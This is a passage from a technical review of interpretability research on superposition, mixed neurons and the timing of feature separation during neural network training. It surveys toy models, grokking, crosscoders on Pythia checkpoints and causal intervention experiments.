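The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises when their directions overlap. A linear model never benefits from representing more features than it has dimensions, but a model with a ReLU can. If two features point in opposite directions and only one is present, the ReLU sets the other's output to zero, so the overlap adds no error.

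Two features in one dimension show the trade-off. The network can ignore the second feature, ignore the first, or store both as h = x₁ − x₂. Storing both gives perfect reconstruction unless both features are present, in which case each output is too low by the smaller of the two values. Let d = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is present, and let the second feature have importance I relative to the first. Storing both then gives a loss of (1 + I)d²/6. Ignoring the second feature gives a loss of I(d/3 − d²/4), because the network can do no better than output the feature's average. Ignoring the first gives a loss of d/3 − d²/4. The table shows which option has the lowest loss, assuming that the shared code has no added constant b. Allowing one would shift the limits slightly.

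| How often each feature is present | Ignore the second if I is | Share if I is | Ignore the first if I is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | below 1 | never | above 1 |
| Half the time | below 0.67 | 0.67 to 1.5 | above 1.5 |
| A tenth of the time | below 0.06 | 0.06 to 17.5 | above 17.5 |

Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each setting and found the same three outcomes, with sharp boundaries between them. With five features in two dimensions, when all features were always present, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and left out the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90 per cent it stored all five as a pentagon.

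These results concern the middle grade of separation. The hidden layer has no activation function, so rotating it does not change the network's output, and a feature with its own direction does not necessarily have its own neuron. Superposition rules out a factored representation of all the features. In a layer where neurons are meaningful units, it also rules out full axis alignment, because there are fewer neurons than features.

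Later work suggests that the boundaries are not always sharp. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) repeated the test in networks that divide the work among several subnetworks, and found no clear jump in most settings. For equally important features, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes an intermediate phase in which directions already overlap but the network still leaves some features out.

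The optimiser matters as well as the data. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained a similar model with 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 dimensions, varying the weight decay while keeping the data the same. With strong weight decay, the model represented roughly as many features as it had dimensions. With weak or negative weight decay, it represented many more, up to nearly all 1,000. Negative weight decay pulls the length of every feature's vector towards 1, so that setting almost guarantees that the model represents most features. The trend across ordinary, positive values is better evidence that weight decay limits superposition.

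### Mixed neurons with room to spare

If mixed neurons arose only because a network had too few neurons, giving it one neuron per feature would eliminate them. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) noted that there are other causes. *Incidental polysemanticity*, by Lecomte and colleagues, describes one that depends on chance at the start of training.

Their network resembles the one in *Toy Models of Superposition*, but has at least as many hidden neurons as features, no constants b, and a penalty on the sum of absolute hidden activities. It sees one feature at a time. For each feature, training changes the size of its weight w on a neuron at a rate proportional to

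(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)|w| − λ,

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Weights above a threshold grow and the rest shrink to zero, so each feature usually ends up on the neuron where its weight happened to be largest at the start.

Two features can start out with their largest weights on the same neuron. If the weights have the same sign, each feature disturbs the other's output, and training pushes at least one of them off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU at the output zeroes the interference, so training doesn't separate them. With n features and m neurons, about n²/2 pairs of features are possible. A given pair shares its largest neuron with probability 1/m, and the signs are opposite half the time, so about n²/(4m) neurons should end up representing more than one feature.

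With 256 features, the formula predicts about 64 mixed neurons in a layer of 256 neurons, and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks across this range and found the formula fairly accurate. It predicts that reducing the count to one mixed neuron would take about 16,000 neurons. The output layer can still distinguish the two features on a mixed neuron, but the code is not axis-aligned.

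A reader commenting on the report predicted that the effect would mostly disappear if features often occurred together. In this network, two features stored as 1 and −1 on the same neuron cancel out when both are present, so training would favor separating them. The reply was that most unrelated features rarely occur together, but that varying how often they do would be a useful test. The effect also requires a hidden neuron that can go negative. A ReLU on the hidden layer would zero out the feature with the negative weight, so the effect could not occur under the constraints that Whittington and colleagues studied.

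*Make Haste Slowly* (2025) proposes a third cause, the speed of learning. Its theory suggests that ReLU networks tend to learn neurons that serve several purposes, because reusing a neuron speeds up training. A clustering method can recover the structure in this kind of mixing, so a mixed neuron is not evidence that the network failed to learn the factors.

### Evidence from larger networks

Liu and colleagues looked for superposition in four families of open language models, which must represent more than fifty thousand tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions. The researchers found strong superposition, and loss fell as the models got wider at about the rate their toy model predicts. This supports the capacity account for directions in these models, so it concerns the middle grade. However, the researchers compared finished models and did not retrain any with a different weight decay.

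Evidence about single neurons is harder to interpret. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that a neuron in a language model can seem to mix two concepts because both use the same word. A neuron that responds to river banks and to savings banks may only be detecting the word "bank". Counting such neurons as mixed would overstate both superposition and accidental mixing.

*SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) supports the idea that the starting point matters in wide networks. It proves that when the target varies along only one direction of the input, the exact solutions with the smallest weights are those in which every active neuron lines up with that direction. One positive and one negative neuron are enough, but these solutions can also use many neurons, so small weights do not determine how many are active. Because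 the target has only one direction, this setting can't show whether two factors would share a neuron.

Lecomte and colleagues suggest an experiment that could distinguish accidental mixing from mixing that the network needs. Researchers would duplicate a mixed neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies so that the network's output stays the same, add a little noise to their incoming weights, and continue training. If the mixing was accidental, each copy might take over one feature. A useful control would be to make the same change to a network with too few neurons for its features, where one extra neuron could relieve only a small part of the shortage.

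## Following the representation through training

Many of the experiments so far compare finished networks, which show what training produced but not when. For example, Zietlow and colleagues altered their pictures from the first training step, so their result shows that the data matter but not at what stage. Researchers use checkpoints, copies of a network's weights saved during training, to find out when a separation appears and what comes before it.

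### How to date a separation

1. Save checkpoints at short intervals early in training and at longer ones later, because much of the change comes early. In the transformers that Shai and colleagues trained, for example, most of the collapse to a factored code was over by about step 1,000.
2. Apply the same measurement to every checkpoint, using the same inputs. Refit any probes each time, because the direction that carries a factor can rotate.
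3. Repeat the whole run with several random seeds.
4. Decide in advance what counts as the moment of separation, such as the steepest rise in a score.
5. Go back to a checkpoint just before that moment, change the suspected cause and continue training. As a control, continue from the same checkpoint without the change.

Step 4 matters because the definition can determine which of two events seems to come first. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) studied 19 checkpoints of two small Pythia language models and 12 properties of text, such as a word's part of speech. They asked whether the training loss becomes sensitive to a property before probes can identify it accurately. They measured sensitivity by calculating how much of the loss gradient lies in the directions a probe uses, correcting for the result expected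 from a probe for random labels.

The first clear peak in sensitivity came before the steepest rise in decodability for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. But about 45 per cent of the sensitivity curves had more than one peak, and choosing the first favours an early date. When Wang and colleagues instead used the point at which sensitivity had reached half its cumulative total, in each model that point came before the steepest rise in decodability for only 4 properties, coincided with it for 5 and came after it for 3.

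### An exact solution for linear networks

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out the full course of training for a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear functions. They assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally. The correlations between inputs and targets then split into modes, each of which links one pattern of inputs to one pattern of targets with a strength s. (Mathematically, these are the singular vectors and singular values of the correlation matrix.)

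Let u be the size of a mode in the network so far, meaning the product of its weights in the two layers. If the weights start small and the modes start out separate, each mode grows as

τ · du/dt = 2u(s − u),

where the time constant τ is the inverse of the learning rate. Growth is slow at first because the gradient in each layer is proportional to the small weights in the other. It then speeds up, and slows again as u approaches s and the error disappears, which gives an S-shaped curve. A mode that starts at size u₀ reaches half its final size at

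t = (τ/2s) · ln((s − u₀)/u₀).

With u₀ = 0.01, this is (τ/6) · ln 299 ≈ 0.95τ for a mode of strength 3 and (τ/2) · ln 99 ≈ 2.30τ for a mode of strength 1.

| Time | Strength 3, share of final size | Strength 1, share of final size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 1% |
| 0.95τ | 50% | 6% |
| 1.5τ | 96% | 17% |
| 2.30τ | nearly 100% | 50% |
| 4τ | nearly 100% | 97% |

Suppose a network receives the size and position of a shape and has to output the position unchanged and the size multiplied by three. The modes are then size, with strength 3, and position, with strength 1. For a while the hidden layer represents little besides size. The network learns position later and represents it along a separate direction, because training pushes the hidden directions of different modes apart until they are at right angles. The resulting representation is factored, but it is axis-aligned only by chance.

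However, the network separates modes of the data, which need not be the factors. Suppose we change only the targets, so that the first is twice the size plus the position and the second is the size plus twice the position. The strengths are still 3 and 1, but the strong mode is now the sum of size and position and the weak one is their difference. At 0.95τ, the first output is about 0.78 times the size plus 0.72 times the position, so the two factors affect it almost equally. Even after training, the hidden directions for size and position are only 60 degrees apart. Size and position are linearly decodable but not factored, although the directions for their sum and difference are at right angles.

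Saxe and colleagues found that these curves also approximated the training of linear networks from small random weights, and of a nonlinear network on the same task. They expect the match with nonlinear networks to depend on the problem.

### Separation that rises and then falls

Combinations of factors can also form their own modes. *How are linear representations learned?* analyses a linear network that learns about red and blue squares and circles. It measures the direction from circles to squares separately for red and blue shapes, then takes the cosine between the two directions. A cosine of 1 means colour does not affect how the network represents shape.

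Besides modes for shape and colour, the data can contain an interaction mode, which distinguishes red squares and blue circles from blue squares and red circles. If r is the variance of the hidden layer's interaction mode divided by that of its shape mode, the cosine is (1 − r)/(1 + r). After very long training, r approaches √(rₓ · r_y), where rₓ and r_y are the same ratio in the inputs and the targets. When the targets label shape and colour separately, r_y is 0, so the cosine approaches 1.

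If rₓ and r_y are both 0.5, the cosine ends at 0.33. But the shape mode grows faster at first, and the interaction mode catches up later. If both modes start at 0.01 in the paper's units, its equations give a cosine that rises from 0 to about 0.90 before it falls. A researcher who measured only at the peak would greatly overestimate the final separation. In a convolutional network trained on 3D Shapes, the cosine also did not rise steadily, and it levelled off well below 1.

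### The order in which generative models learn concepts

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) studied the order of learning in diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. They trained the models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. The models learned colour in fewer training steps when red and blue contrasted more, and size in fewer steps when the large and small circles differed more. Because the researchers varied these differences directly, this is good evidence that the order of learning depends on how strongly each factor changes the picture.

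Early in training, the models got only the stronger factor right. If that was colour, they drew a large blue circle when asked for a small blue one. Later, their outputs shifted quite suddenly towards the correct combination. With plain requests, some of the five runs produced small blue circles nearly every time after about 8,000 steps, while others never reached that accuracy. But when the researchers added a component for "blue" to the model's internal activity, or exaggerated the colour in the request, all five runs succeeded from about 6,000 steps.

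Testing outputs with plain requests would therefore date the ability about 2,000 steps too late, or miss it entirely. Park and colleagues also inserted the final checkpoint's request-processing module into earlier checkpoints. In the cases where plain requests worked in the finished model, they now started working at about the same point in training as the other methods. This suggests that the later steps mostly taught the model to connect requests to an ability it already had.

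The gap was larger with photographs of celebrities. A model trained without images of women with hats did not generate them when prompted within 2 million training steps, but changing its internal activity produced them from about step 500,000. These experiments show that a model can change one factor without changing the other, but not which grade of separation its activity has reached.

### Regular structure before sudden generalisation

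Grokking shows more clearly what happens before a sudden change. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30 per cent of all pairs of numbers. They first worked out how the trained network adds. It represents each number as angles on five circles and combines the angles of the two numbers using trigonometric identities. Each circle has its own frequency, which determines how far the angle moves when the number increases by 1.

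The network keeps these frequencies largely separate. In 433 of its 512 MLP neurons, a formula with a single frequency explains over 85 per cent of the variance. The frequencies are parts of the network's method rather than factors of the data, but they make it possible to follow the method as it forms. Nanda and colleagues used two measures:

- Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies contribute to the output. It falls as the circles become useful.
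- Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when the researchers remove those frequencies. It rises as the network comes to rely on the circles instead of memorised answers.

The network memorised the training examples during the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data). Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. Test loss dropped suddenly only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed the memorised solution. The regular structure therefore grew gradually and was largely in place before the network generalised.

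Both measures require knowing the five frequencies, which the researchers found in the finished network. Barez and colleagues note that progress measures typically work this way. Such measures show when the final mechanism formed, but they can miss a structure that the network built and then abandoned. Nanda and colleagues also had no way to predict when the sudden change would come.

The networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, and they took longer when weight decay was weaker. The auxiliary loss that Sheppard and colleagues added made generalisation happen sooner. Barez and colleagues also describe two related studies. Varma and colleagues explained grokking as competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one that is more efficient under weight decay. They correctly predicted that a network could stop generalising if training continued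 on too little data. Liu and colleagues could induce or eliminate grokking by changing the size of the initial weights.

### Features across language-model checkpoints

Nobody understands a whole language model well enough to define such measures for everything it learns. Researchers instead use crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders that process several checkpoints together. A crosscoder describes the model's activations at every checkpoint with one shared set of latents, but gives each latent a separate direction at each checkpoint. Training the crosscoder shrinks a latent's direction towards zero at checkpoints where the feature is absent, so the direction's length shows how strongly the feature is present.

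In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models. Some features existed at random initialization and gradually faded, but most began to form around step 1,000. Features that respond to the previous token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and those related to induction mostly between 10,000 and 100,000. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation across 100 features was only 0.31, so complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in timing.

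Ge and colleagues also found that most features changed direction sharply around step 1,000, to directions nearly orthogonal to their earlier ones. This compares each feature with itself over time, so it does not show that different features became orthogonal to each other, as a factored representation would require.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) also estimates how much each latent contributes to subject–verb agreement at different checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, accuracy rose from near chance after 128 million tokens of training to over 90 per cent after 4 billion, then stayed about level, but the features kept changing. Across checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, a latent for the word ending "-ans" had 53 per cent of its total effect at the first checkpoint, while one for prepositions had 99 per cent at the last.

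In the multilingual model BLOOM-1B, features shared by several languages replaced some features that had been specific to one. This resembles the opposite of fracture, since one feature replaces several that did the same job. But most of the features that Hindi shared with other languages only detected punctuation or brackets. Bayazit and colleagues caution that their results depend on which checkpoints they chose, and that their gradient-based estimates do not guarantee a causal effect.

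### Order in time and cause

One structure can always form before another without causing it, but people often infer causation from the order. In the linear network, the mode of strength 3 always reaches half its size before the mode of strength 1, but neither affects the other. If we remove the strong mode from the data, the weak one still reaches half its size at 2.30τ. We can test for causation by blocking or delaying the first event and checking whether the second still happens on time.

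Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, ran this kind of test on BERT. During ordinary training, some attention heads suddenly began to focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, the model became much better at preferring grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. To test whether the first change caused the second, they added a loss term that penalised or rewarded attention between these related words. In one version they removed the penalty at step 3,000. The table shows averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps.

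| Attention between grammatically related words | Prediction loss | Grammar test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Penalised until step 3,000 | 1.75 | 0.75 |

The drop from 0.74 to 0.67 is evidence that this attention contributes to grammatical ability. Chen and colleagues call it necessary, but 0.67 is well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the models must have learned some grammar in another way. The penalty may also lower the score simply by making useful words harder to attend to. A matched control would penalise attention between the same number of unrelated words.

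Timing made a large difference. A short period of suppression helped slightly, while a long one prevented the sudden change in attention. The models did worst when the researchers removed the penalty in the middle of a different transition, which began around step 6,000. An experiment that removes a loss term at only one moment could therefore be misleading.

Another option is to hold chosen activations at fixed values throughout training, a method that *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) introduces and uses to isolate how the parts of an induction circuit form. If one part forms sooner when another is in place from the start, then waiting for the second part was delaying the first. Researchers can also delay a factor's appearance in the data, as Lampinen and colleagues did when they taught networks a hard feature before an easy one.

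In *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026), Rasal, Kori and colleagues changed the early part of training to influence disentanglement. They studied diffusion autoencoders, in which an encoder produces a code and a diffusion model reconstructs the picture from it. Across 25 seeds on 3D Shapes, the networks reconstructed pictures about equally well but differed widely in disentanglement scores. Runs in which reconstruction and disentanglement improved together, more gradually, ended with higher disentanglement than runs in which reconstruction improved first. The two groups had already diverged after 576,000 of the 3 million training pictures.

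The researchers suspected that the amount of noise in the pictures early in training affected which path a run took. They kept the architecture and loss weighting fixed, started training with a limited range of noise levels, and gradually widened it to the full range. Runs that started with low noise took the path with gradual improvement in both, and runs that started with high noise took the other. This is good evidence that early training influences the path, because all the runs eventually used the same range.

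The noise schedule's effect on the final representation is less clear. Rasal and colleagues combined the schedule with a new loss weighting and with changes that limit shortcuts around the code. In a larger network, the combination raised average DCI disentanglement from 0.83 to 0.93 over ten seeds, but the loss weighting alone also reached 0.93. The other changes mainly made the results more consistent, reducing the standard deviation between seeds from 0.077 to 0.043.
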